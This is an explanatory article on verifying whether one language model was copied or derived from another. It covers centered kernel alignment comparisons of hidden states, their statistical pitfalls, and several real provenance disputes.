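# Verifying who owns a model from its hidden layers

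## What an ownership check tries to show, and why it looks inside the model

Model ownership verification tests whether one machine-learning model descends from another. It is needed because a large language model can cost many millions of dollars to train and almost nothing to copy. Anyone who has its weights, the numbers set by training, can train it further on new data, remove parts of it or merge it with another model, then release the result under a new name. The developer of the original (the source model) may want to show that the other model (the suspect model) started as a copy. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) count a model as derived if it inherits a substantial part of its weights from the source, along with the behaviour they produce. Some checks compare only the two models' outputs, while others compare what the models compute in the layers between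 input and output. Early research dealt with image classifiers, but most recent work concerns language models.

One such question became national news in South Korea in the first three days of 2026. On January 1 Seokhyun Ko, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, wrote on LinkedIn that Upstage's model Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko had compared the models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the values passing through each layer, and found them 96.8 percent similar in some sections. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required models built from scratch, so it could have lost its place over the charge. On January 2 Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, disclosed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training)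 in a livestreamed session, Digital Today reported. He argued that the LayerNorm parameters make up about 0.0004 percent of the model and look alike in any two language models. On January 3 Ko apologised for going public before cross-checking.

The error came from the measure Ko used, cosine similarity, which shows whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm values are nearly all positive, and long lists of positive numbers point in much the same direction whatever their pattern. If the values in two unrelated lists scatter by a fifth around their average, their cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.96. Subtracting each list's average first removes this agreement. In Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, the raw similarity of 0.95 to 0.99 fell to about 0.01 after this correction. INTELLECT-3, which its developer fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air,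 scored about 1.0 against its parent on the corrected measure. Microsoft's independent Phi-3.5-MoE scored 0.02.

Ko found a resemblance but had no baseline to judge it by. Upstage could show that the resemblance was not evidence of derivation, but this did not establish that its model was independent. Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm weights alone cannot decide whether one model derives from another, and recommended comparing other weights or the models' internal representations. To show independence, Upstage had to open its training record.

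An allegation against Huawei six months earlier ended less clearly. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parameter blocks for each piece of text). *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely the attention weights spread in each layer and correlated the resulting profiles between models. Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models compared lay between 0.3 and 0.7. That is a striking outlier, but pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, and twelve models are a small sample for estimating how often chance or shared methods would produce such a high correlation. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes provenance methods in general for lacking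 provable control over their error rates.

The accusers also pointed to a Qwen team copyright notice left in Huawei's released code (Zhang, 2025, TMTPost). Huawei's laboratory replied that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It also said that it had followed open-source practice and marked the code components it reused, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The copyright notice is evidence only about the code, since a developer can reuse code without reusing weights. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) still listed Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin" in a version dated February 2026.

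### Layers, hidden states and probe inputs

Meta's Llama-2-7B is a useful example of what an ownership check can compare. It is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers. The list then passes through 32 layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and outputs a new list of the same length. The model uses the last list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step picks the next one.

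The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and each number in it is an activation. For a twelve-token sentence, the model computes 384 hidden states across the 32 layers, or about 1.6 million activations, before it outputs its first new word.

To compare two models, a verifier feeds both the same texts, called probe inputs, and records the hidden states at a chosen layer. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 200 probe inputs and mostly layer 18. For Llama-2-7B, one hidden state per input gives a table of 200 rows and 4,096 columns.

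Zhang and colleagues first ran a simple test that suggests why ancestry should be visible in such a table. They trained a small classifier on Llama-2-7B's hidden states at layer 18 to tell true answers from false ones, then applied it unchanged to the hidden states of other models. It was right about 80 percent of the time on models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B, but did little better than chance on unrelated models such as Mistral. Fine-tuning had evidently left the distinction between true and false in roughly the same place in the hidden states, whereas in separately trained models it was somewhere else.

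The classifier makes a poor ownership check. It needs exactly 4,096 numbers, and pruning (cutting parts out of a model) can leave 2,560 or 2,048. Someone who wants to hide a copy can also reorder the units in a layer and adjust the surrounding weights so that the outputs stay the same. REEF therefore uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score of how similarly two models arrange the probe inputs relative to one another.

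### Who holds what, and who may look

The owner of the source model has its weights and training records, and often chooses the probe inputs. If the model is closed, the owner wants to keep the weights secret. It also has reason to hide the probes, because an operator who knew them could train the suspect model to behave differently on those texts. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, explicitly assume that the adversary cannot see the owner's secret verification mechanisms. The suspect's operator has the rest of the evidence. A guilty operator wants to conceal the model's origin, but an innocent one has as much reason to protect its weights and training methods, especially from a competitor who has accused it. The verifier, who runs the comparison and reaches a verdict, may be the owner, a court's expert or another third party. Of these,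 the owner has an obvious interest in the result.

How much the verifier can do depends on what the operator exposes.

| Access to the suspect | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|
| Text only | Compare answers and style, or look for a response that the owner planted |
| Output probabilities | Compare how the models rank possible next tokens, without the noise of sampling |
| Hidden states | Compare internal representations on the probe inputs, layer by layer |
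| Full weights | Compare the parameters directly, and run any of the other checks on any input |

Researchers call text-only access "black-box" and full access "white-box". In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "grey-box" for cases where the verifier gets only some of the model's internal information.

A verifier who has both sets of weights may not need hidden states. Zhang and Goldstein compared methods on LeaFBench, a benchmark that Shao and colleagues built from 149 versions of seven base models. They measured AUC, the chance that a random related pair of models scores higher than a random unrelated pair. Zhang and Goldstein's method, which compares weights, reached 1.000, and two other weight-based methods reached at least 0.994. REEF, which compares hidden states, reached 0.896. The case for hidden states is strongest when the operator will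 not hand over the weights but might release a limited set of internal values or let someone compute on them.

### Where output checks work and where they fail

Comparing outputs requires the least from the operator, and it has settled at least one dispute. In 2024 a student team at Stanford released Llama3-V, a model that reads images as well as text. Users noticed that its structure, code and tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University. The decisive evidence was that Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo slips. MiniCPM's developers had spent months scanning and labelling these characters and had not published the data, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024). Llama3-V also made the same mistakes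 as MiniCPM, Tsinghua's Liu Zhiyuan noted in SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*. The Stanford developers apologised and conceded that the models were "very similar", according to Peng, in *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project for AI*.

That check worked because the source model had a rare skill from private data and the copyists had not trained it away. Few owners will have both advantages. Similar answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence of copying. Zhang and Goldstein, for example, cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical responses to many open-ended prompts.

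Different answers prove little either. An operator can change them without changing the weights, by adding a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) or giving the model retrieved documents. A filter can block the replies that would reveal a copy, and a second model can paraphrase the rest. Fine-tuning also changes the answers. Even an unmodified copy may answer the same question differently on two occasions because it samples its tokens at random, and these small differences build up in models that write out long chains of reasoning.

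Yang and colleagues tested four earlier black-box methods with Qwen3-8B as the source and sampling switched on. The methods had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.70, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. REEF, which has access to hidden states, scored 0.96.

The paper's own method, TOPF, also scored 0.96, and it needs only the suspect's text. It runs each response through the source model and several reference models, records the probability each model assigns to every token, and checks whether the suspect looks closer to the source than to the references. With Qwen2.5-7B as the source, TOPF scored 1.00 and REEF only 0.74, but with Llama-3.1-8B, TOPF scored 0.82 and REEF 0.95. Looking inside the model therefore doesn't always give a better score, and "output checks fail" is too strong as a general rule. Internal access does let the verifier feed probe inputs straight to the model, bypassing the system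 prompt, the filter and the sampling step.

### Fingerprints and planted signatures

All the methods so far look for a fingerprint, a feature that the source model already has as a by-product of its training. A planted signature, or watermark, is a mark that the owner deliberately trains into the model before release, such as a fixed reply to a secret phrase. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Liu and colleagues point out that essentially the same trigger-and-response technique is called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another.

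The distinction affects what an owner can still do once a dispute has begun. A fingerprint requires no change to the model, so it is available for models already in circulation. An owner has to plan a signature in advance and do extra training to embed it, which may slightly worsen the model. The two methods also support different kinds of inference. To check for a signature, the verifier uses a secret key to look for a particular mark that an unrelated model would not be expected to contain. Fingerprinting instead requires the verifier to decide how much similarity is too much, and Liu and colleagues describe such conclusions as generally probabilistic.

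### Similar, derived, and first

Accusers tend to treat three separate claims as one: that two models are similar, that one derives from the other, and that the claimant made the original. Ko's case against Upstage failed at the step from similarity to derivation.

A genuine link between two sets of weights doesn't show how the models are related. Both may descend from a third model that neither party made, or they may share only a random initialisation. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two random initialisations on two datasets, and their method linked the models that shared an initialisation, even when the training data differed. They count such pairs as related, though neither model is a copy of the other. The method also can't reconstruct a family tree, for instance by determining which of two related models a third is closer to.

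Owners also can't use a CKA score to show which model came first, because swapping the two models in the formula doesn't change the score. A thief who compares a stolen model with the original gets the same number as the owner. The owner therefore needs other evidence, such as dated records.

Derivation can also be legitimate. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched its model Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* described how a developer discovered the link without a fingerprint, by routing Cursor's traffic through a local server and reading the model's name there. Cursor confirmed the link and said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built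 on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. A technical check could have established the derivation, but not that a contract allowed it. *Stemma* (2026), which presents another provenance method, advises against using its scores as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement, and notes that false positives can cause legal and reputational harm.

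### The evidence is itself confidential

When both models are open, anyone can download them and repeat the comparison. Checking is harder when at least one model is closed, because a convincing check then needs hidden states or weights from a party with commercial reasons to withhold them. Sharing only hidden states is still risky, since enough of them can help a recipient reconstruct some of the weights. Publishing the probe inputs in advance lets a dishonest operator prepare for them, but an honest operator who can't see them has no way to tell whether the owner picked the texts that happened to look worst for the operator.

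Upstage resolved this within a day by disclosing its training records on a livestream, with its place in a national programme at stake. Another operator might well refuse if it had less to gain from clearing its name, or more to lose by showing its records to rivals, and nobody could tell from the refusal whether it had copied anything.

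## Comparing hidden states with centered kernel alignment

One of the first approaches to comparing language models' hidden states was to train classifiers on them, as in the true-or-false classifier that preceded REEF. EasyDetector, a 2024 method, also trains simple classifiers on the source model's activations and tests whether they still separate the same categories in the suspect model, according to Liu and colleagues. For the true-or-false classifier, Zhang and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and paired each with a true answer and a false one. They trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest.

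They tried four kinds of classifier, and their figure of about 80 percent for derivatives is a rough summary. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, was right 80 percent of the time on Llama-2-7B itself, 74 to 76 percent on four fine-tuned derivatives, and 45 to 51 percent on four unrelated models. When trained at layer 18, it still scored 66 to 68 percent on the derivatives' hidden states at layer 30.

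A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total exceeds a cut-off. It fails on a pruned or reordered model because pruning removes some of the activations and reordering matches weights with the wrong ones. Retraining the classifier on the suspect model would fix both problems, but its success would no longer be evidence of ownership, because unrelated models also represent the difference between true and false and a retrained classifier could succeed on them too.

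An older approach measures the distance between the two models' activations without using a classifier. *Copy, Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepJudge, a method of this kind for small image and audio classifiers. DeepJudge feeds both models the same inputs, subtracts one model's output at a given layer from the other's, and averages the length of the difference. It also creates its own test inputs by adjusting an ordinary input for each unit until the unit's activation passes a threshold based on its highest activation on the training data.

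DeepJudge sets its cut-off with a control group. Chen and colleagues trained independent models with the source's architecture, using either different data or a different random start, and measured their distances from the source. They used a statistical test to find a lower bound for those distances at 99 percent confidence. On each internal measure, a suspect counted as a copy if its distance was below 60 percent of that bound. Every measure separated fine-tuned and pruned copies from the controls perfectly. But these copies kept the source's layout, so each unit in one model had the counterpart in the other that is needed to subtract their activations.

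### How REEF computes its score

REEF doesn't require the units of two models to match, because it compares how similar sentences are to each other within each model. Two models may represent a sentence with completely different numbers, yet both place it close to a second sentence and far from a third.

The verifier starts with a table of hidden states for each model, X for the suspect and Y for the source. The 200 texts in the main experiments came from TruthfulQA. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which token's hidden state represents the text. The last token is a natural choice because its state can draw on all the tokens before it, but a verifier would have to choose the token in advance, since a different choice could change the score.

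The next step is to compute each model's Gram matrix, which is K = XXᵀ for the suspect and has the same form for the source. The entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the hidden states for texts i and j, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding activations. It is positive when the states point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The matrix is 200 × 200 whether each state has 2,048 or 4,096 activations, so models of different widths can be compared.

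The next step is to centre the Gram matrix K, which removes whatever all the hidden states have in common. This is equivalent to subtracting the average hidden state from each row of X before computing K. The centred matrix is HKH, where H = I − (1/m)11ᵀ, m is the number of probes, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones.

Finally, the verifier computes

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y)),

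with HSIC(X, Y) = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (m − 1)².

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures statistical dependence. Here the trace, tr, is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two centred Gram matrices. The factor (m − 1)² cancels, so CKA is the cosine similarity of the two centred matrices, each flattened into a vector.

The "kernel" in centered kernel alignment is the rule for comparing two hidden states. The linear kernel is their inner product. Zhang and colleagues also tried a kernel based on the distance between states and got similar results. They kept the linear kernel because it takes less computation.

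In REEF's first experiment, derived models scored above 0.8 and unrelated models scored below 0.5, and the paper uses the same two values to classify its later results. These values describe a gap among the models that Zhang and colleagues happened to test. Unlike DeepJudge's cut-off, they don't come from a statistical test on a control group, and they have no associated error rate.

### A small example

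Suppose that model A has only two activations per hidden state, and that four probes give (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Model B produces the same four states but attaches them to different probes: (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1). Both sets average to zero, so centring changes nothing. The Gram matrices are:

```
      Model A                Model B
  4   -4    0    0       4    0   -4    0
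 -4    4    0    0       0    1    0   -1
  0    0    1   -1      -4    0    4    0
  0    0   -1    1       0   -1    0    1
```

In model A the first probe is the opposite of the second, while in model B it is the opposite of the third. Multiplying the matrices entry by entry and adding the products gives 16 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 25. The squared entries of each matrix sum to 68, so the CKA is 25/√(68 × 68) = 25/68, or about 0.37.

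If we swap the two activations in an exact copy of model A, so that (2, 0) becomes (0, 2) and so on, the inner products stay the same and the CKA with the original is 1. Under a direct distance like DeepJudge's, the unrelated model B looks closer to A than the reordered copy does, because the average distance from A is 1.12 for B and 2.12 for the copy.

The two models score 0.37 even though they represent different pairs of probes as opposites. The entire score comes from the diagonal of the matrices, where each probe is compared with itself. These diagonal entries inflate the scores of unrelated models when there are few probes and the hidden states have many dimensions.

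Centring guards against the mistake in Ko's accusation against Upstage, where a shared average made unrelated lists look alike. If we add 10 to the first activation of every hidden state in both A and B, the similarity of their Gram matrices rises to 0.98 without centring but stays at 0.37 with it.

### Which changes leave the score alone

The swap is one case of a general rule. Reordering or rotating the coordinates of the hidden states means multiplying the table X by a matrix Q for which QQᵀ = I. The new Gram matrix is

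(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ,

which is the old one. CKA depends on X only through this matrix, so it can't change. Zhang and colleagues prove the result for reordering, and the same line of algebra covers every rotation.

Multiplying all of one model's activations by the same nonzero number c does not change CKA. This multiplies the model's Gram matrix, and so the numerator of CKA, by c². The denominator is also multiplied by c², because the expression under its square root is multiplied by c⁴. Adding the same vector to every hidden state does not change CKA either, because centring removes it.

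The rule stops at uniform rescaling. The REEF paper describes CKA as invariant to "column-wise scaling", but its proof uses one factor for all the columns. Stretching some activations more than others does change the score, and so does deleting some of them. Here is what happens to model A in the small example:

| Change to a copy of model A | CKA with the original |
|---|---|
| Swap the two activations | 1 |
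| Double every activation | 1 |
| Delete the second activation | 0.97 |
| Delete the first activation | 0.24 |
| Multiply the second activation by ten | 0.28 |

The two deletions affect the CKA score so differently because the first activation varies more across the probes (from −2 to 2) than the second (from −1 to 1), and CKA gives most weight to the directions in which hidden states vary most. A pruned model can therefore keep a high score if the pruning leaves those directions intact.

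The last row is more troubling because this copy scores lower than the unrelated model B. In a simple network, an operator could multiply an activation by ten and divide the next layer's matching weights by ten without changing the output. This is harder in transformers because they rescale each hidden state as a whole between layers. Still, REEF's theorem does not guarantee protection against every change that preserves a model's output.

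### Tests on Llama-2-7B

The first experiment compared Llama-2-7B with six derivatives and six unrelated models of similar size, including Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues computed CKA between every layer of Llama-2-7B and every layer of each other model. The derivatives averaged 0.96 and the unrelated models 0.24. At layer 18 alone, the averages were 0.997 and 0.22, so the later tests used only that layer.

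The gap between derived and unrelated models depends on the number and source of the probe texts. With 10 to 1,000 texts from TruthfulQA, derivatives scored close to 1, while the scores of unrelated models fell as the number of texts grew and mostly settled after 200 to 300. Zhang and colleagues also tried four other collections of text. The gap was widest on TruthfulQA, at about 0.8, but only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about social groups. The headline averages therefore show the method under favourable conditions.

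The paper then tests how much change a derivative can undergo before its score drops, and compares REEF with two scores computed from weights. PCS puts all of a model's weights into one long list and takes the cosine similarity between the two models' lists. ICS does the same with combinations of weights from the last two layers, chosen so that certain rearrangements of the model leave them unchanged. A selection of the results, all with Llama-2-7B as the source:

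| Suspect model | Change | PCS | ICS | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | Fine-tuning, 370 million tokens | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| WizardMath-7B | Fine-tuning, 1.8 billion tokens | 0.025 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Chinese-Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuning, 13 billion tokens | 0.013 | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| Code Llama-7B | Further training, 500 billion tokens | 0.011 | 0.255 | 0.995 |
| Llemma-7B | Further training, 700 billion tokens | 0.010 | 0.226 | 0.996 |
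| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Pruning to a smaller shape, then training | 0.000 | 0.351 | 0.968 |
| Wanda-pruned Llama-2-7B | Removal of individual weights | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.999 |

Llama-2-7B was originally trained on 2 trillion tokens. Llemma's further training added about a third more, yet its score hardly changed, which is impressive. Zhang and colleagues knew of no derivative that had been trained further than Llemma, and they acknowledge that they have no evidence for larger amounts of further training.

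The comparison with weights is less decisive than it looks. PCS falls sharply between Vicuna and WizardMath, yet ICS gives WizardMath 0.999, so the weights that ICS uses can hardly have changed. PCS probably failed because the two lists of weights no longer lined up. Adding a single token to the vocabulary could cause this, because the extra numbers would shift everything after them. That is a flaw in one way of comparing weights, and a verifier could fix it by matching up the layers first. The newer weight-based methods that Zhang and Goldstein tested did better than REEF.

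REEF's advantage also shrinks with other source models. For a coding model fine-tuned from Qwen-2.5-7B, ICS scored 0.946 and REEF 0.941. For Mathstral, a mathematics model derived from Mistral-7B, PCS (0.980) and ICS (0.988) both scored higher than REEF (0.934). These results show that weight comparisons can still work after ordinary fine-tuning, although high scores alone don't make a method better at telling models apart.

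REEF can compare models of different widths, which makes it useful for pruned models. Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B has half as many activations per hidden state as its parent. It scored 0.937 straight after pruning and 0.968 after further training, which brought its representations closer to the parent's. In a separate series, Zhang and colleagues removed up to 90 percent of the parameters in blocks, or up to 27 of the 32 layers, without any retraining, and REEF still identified the source. But some of these models predicted text too badly to be useful to a thief, so the results for the retrained Sheared-LLaMA models are better evidence about realistic cases.

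Reordering gave a score of exactly 1, as the algebra requires. PCS fell to 0 for all three models. ICS fell to 0.19 for Llama-2-7B but stayed at 0.98 for Mistral-7B and 0.99 for Qwen-1.5-7B. A fourth method, which compares the models' raw output scores, also gave 0. That shouldn't happen if the reordering left the outputs unchanged, so the experiment may have shuffled tables of numbers without producing a disguised model that still worked.

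### Merged models and models trained on the same data

A suspect model may be a merge of several parent models. EvoLLM-JP-7B is a weighted average of three models, and REEF scored it at 0.964, 0.953 and 0.937 against them. Zhang and colleagues count this as identifying all three parents. But they also treat EvoLLM-JP-7B as a derivative of Mistral-7B and report a score of 0.952 between those two, which is within the range of the parents' scores. The high scores may therefore reflect only that these models all belong to the Mistral family, and another Mistral derivative that was not part of the merge might have scored just as well.

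FuseLLM-7B's developers began with Llama-2-7B and trained it to reproduce the combined output probabilities of Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B. Its REEF scores were 0.9996 for Llama-2-7B, 0.67 for OpenLLaMA and 0.62 for MPT-7B. Zhang and colleagues say REEF remains effective for OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B, although both scores fall in the gap between 0.5 and 0.8.

If all the scores come from the same probes and layer, FuseLLM's 0.62 against MPT-7B is no evidence that MPT-7B contributed anything. CKA is a cosine, and two lists of numbers that point in almost the same direction must make almost the same angle with any third list. FuseLLM and Llama-2-7B are nearly identical by this measure, so Llama-2-7B must score between 0.60 and 0.64 against MPT-7B without any merging. That range is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, which lists MPT-7B among the unrelated models that scored below 0.5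 against Llama-2-7B.

The remaining merger results are best ignored because they appear to contain a copying error. The paper reports 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991 for FuseChat-7B against three much larger models, and the same three numbers, in the same order, for the three versions of Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B.

The hardest case for a verifier is a suspect trained independently on the same data as the source. To create one, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on the 57-billion-token dataset used to train an existing model, 1.5-Pints, but they changed the data order and adjusted settings such as the learning rate. They then fine-tuned it in two stages. Across four layers, the final version scored 0.99 to 1.00 against its own earlier stage and 0.76 to 0.79 against the original 1.5-Pints.

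Zhang and colleagues present this as a success because the true parent scored clearly higher. But in a dispute, the verifier may have only the claimant's model, without the true parent for comparison, and would see only a score of 0.79 for two models that share a dataset but no weights. That score is just under the 0.8 that all the derivatives in the first experiment exceeded, and more than three times the average for unrelated models.

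## Why unrelated models also score high, and features meant to separate them

Two models that share a dataset but no weights scored 0.79, and other unrelated models also score high. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, ran REEF on fourteen models from seven families that do not derive from one another. Every pair from different families scored above 0.5, the value below which the REEF paper counts models as unrelated. These scores are high partly because few probes and many dimensions statistically inflate CKA, and partly because separately trained models really do come to arrange texts in similar ways.

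### Inflated scores from too few probes

To isolate the statistical part, Tang and colleagues drew two independent tables of random numbers from a normal distribution, so there was no similarity to find, and computed CKA as if the tables were hidden states. With 200 probes and 8,192 dimensions, the score was 0.976.

Unrelated models score high because of the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which also explains the score of 0.37 between models A and B in the small example above. Suppose every activation is an independent random draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The inner product of a hidden state with itself is a sum of d squares, so it is about d. The inner product of two different states is a sum of d products with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a total around √d in size. With 8,192 dimensions, the diagonal entries are about 8,192 and the others are typically around 90 in size. Any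 two such matrices are nearly the same, so CKA, the cosine similarity between them, is high.

A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. With m probes, the diagonal adds about md² to each matrix's sum of squares, and the roughly m² other entries add about m²d. When the verifier multiplies two independent matrices entry by entry, the off-diagonal products cancel on average and only md² remains. Therefore

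CKA ≈ md² / (md² + m²d) = d / (d + m).

With 200 probes and 8,192 dimensions, pure noise scores 0.976, the same as in the simulation. With 200 probes and the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B, it scores 0.953. At that width, a verifier would need about 78,000 probes to bring the score down to 0.05.

A better estimator is cheaper than more probes. Debiased CKA replaces HSIC in the CKA formula with

```
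HSIC_u(K, L) = [ tr(K̃L̃)
               + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((m − 1)(m − 2))
               − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (m − 2) ] / (m(m − 3))
```

Here K̃ and L̃ are the two models' Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. The first term sums the products of matching off-diagonal entries. The other two terms replace ordinary centring, which would put values back on the diagonal. On the random data, the score fell from 0.976 to 0.001.

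For models A and B in the small example, debiasing changes the score from 0.37 to −0.5, while an exact copy of A still scores 1. Debiased scores can be negative because the estimator is designed to be right on average, so the scores of unrelated data must fall on both sides of zero. They scatter widely here because the example has only four probes, the fewest the formula allows.

Unlike random numbers, real hidden states vary mostly along a small number of directions, so d in d/(d + m) should be roughly that number rather than the count of activations. The REEF paper reports an average score of 0.22 for unrelated models at layer 18, which would be impossible with 200 probes if d were the count of activations. Even if bias accounted for the whole score, d would be only about 56.

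In practice, the bias is the smaller problem. Tang and colleagues computed REEF scores for the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models, using layer 18 and 200 TruthfulQA texts. Debiasing lowered the average score from 0.718 to 0.646 for unrelated pairs and from 0.843 to 0.801 for related pairs, which widened the gap between the averages only from 0.125 to 0.155. The correction takes almost no extra computation, so there is little reason to leave it out.

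### Separately trained models converge

Tang and colleagues then looked for the source of the similarity that remains after debiasing. They compared the base versions of the seven models: Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-1.7B. The debiased scores of the 21 pairs ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, scored 0.77.

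All seven models are transformers, so their architecture alone might have made them similar. To test this, the researchers kept each architecture but replaced all the weights with random ones. The average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46, with most pairs between 0.31 and 0.54, so training accounts for about a third of the original average.

Even models with random weights show some similarity, probably because they receive the same texts. Texts that share many words or the same last token start out with similar numbers in any model, and random layers may leave them fairly close together. If so, part of the similarity between any two language models comes from the probe texts.

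Tang and colleagues connect the effect of training to research on representation convergence, which suggests that models trained on similar data for similar tasks learn similar representations. One well-known version, the Platonic representation hypothesis of 2024, is that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve. The random-weight experiment is consistent with these ideas, but it can't separate the effect of similar data from the effect of a shared objective, because all seven models were trained to predict text.

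Convergence is harder to correct than bias because it can make an unrelated model score higher than a true relative. After debiasing, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 against the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version, so no threshold can accept the instruction-tuned version and reject Qwen2.5-7B.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) had run into the same problem in *FNF* in January 2026. Using passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they found a CKA of 0.857 between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM4-9B. ChatGLM2-6B scored 0.907 against Llama-3-8B, but only 0.748 against ChatGLM3-6B, which has the same architecture and much of the same training data. They don't mention debiasing, so bias may explain some of this. Not all unrelated models scored high. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.37 against Amber and 0.42 against OpenLLaMA-7B, which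 other developers trained from scratch with the Llama architecture.

### Why tests of REEF reached opposite verdicts

REEF's worst result came in the largest test by Tang and colleagues, which covered 56 models, eight from each of seven families. These included fine-tuned, merged and quantized versions (quantization stores weights at lower precision). The base and instruction-tuned models served as sources, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. At a threshold of 0.5, REEF flagged every pair as related, so its true negative rate was 0 percent.

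But REEF performed respectably in other tests. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) measured an AUC of 0.878 for it on a version of LeaFBench with 65 models. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, September 2026) compared 22 models with their documented parents and with other candidates. REEF's AUC was 0.968 when the wrong candidates came from other families and 0.951 when they included close relatives.

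These results are compatible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three related pairs score 0.80, 0.89 and 0.98, and three unrelated pairs score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.83. The related pair scores higher in eight of the nine comparisons, so the AUC is 0.89. A threshold of 0.5 would still flag all six pairs as related. Raising it to 0.85 would clear every unrelated pair but miss one related pair.

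Tang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 because earlier papers had, and the REEF paper based that value on a gap in scores measured against Llama-2-7B. The true negative rate of 0 percent is therefore stronger evidence against reusing a threshold for a different source model than against the score itself. Related pairs averaged 0.889 and unrelated pairs 0.728, so a higher threshold would have worked better, though the overlap in the smaller test suggests that it would still have misclassified some pairs.

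AUC can also make a method look better than it would be in a dispute. Zeng and colleagues ranked the candidates by REEF score for each of 22 suspects. The true parent came first for 15 suspects (68 percent) and in the top three for 21. Evidently, a method with a high AUC over all pairs can still pick the wrong parent for an individual suspect, especially when siblings and ancestors are among the candidates. On LeaFBench, Zhang, Xu and Zheng also set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of unrelated pairs. At that threshold, REEF caught 63 percent of the derivatives.

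One disagreement remains after all this. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, tested REEF on 36 derivatives of Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated models. At the same threshold of 0.5, it flagged none of the unrelated models and missed eight derivatives. A difference between thresholds and rankings can't explain why one team cleared every unrelated model at 0.5 and another cleared none. Looking at the source models and probe texts helps:

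| Tested by | Source model | Probe texts | REEF or CKA scores of unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF paper | Llama-2-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.22 on average |
| SELF paper | Llama-2-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.19 to 0.24 |
| SELF paper | Llama-2-7B | SST2 | 0.59 to 0.68 |
| FNF paper | Llama-2-7B-chat | WikiText-2 | 0.37 and 0.42 |
| FNF paper | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | WikiText-2 | 0.68 to 0.86 |
| Tang and colleagues | 14 models from seven newer families | TruthfulQA | 0.73 on average |

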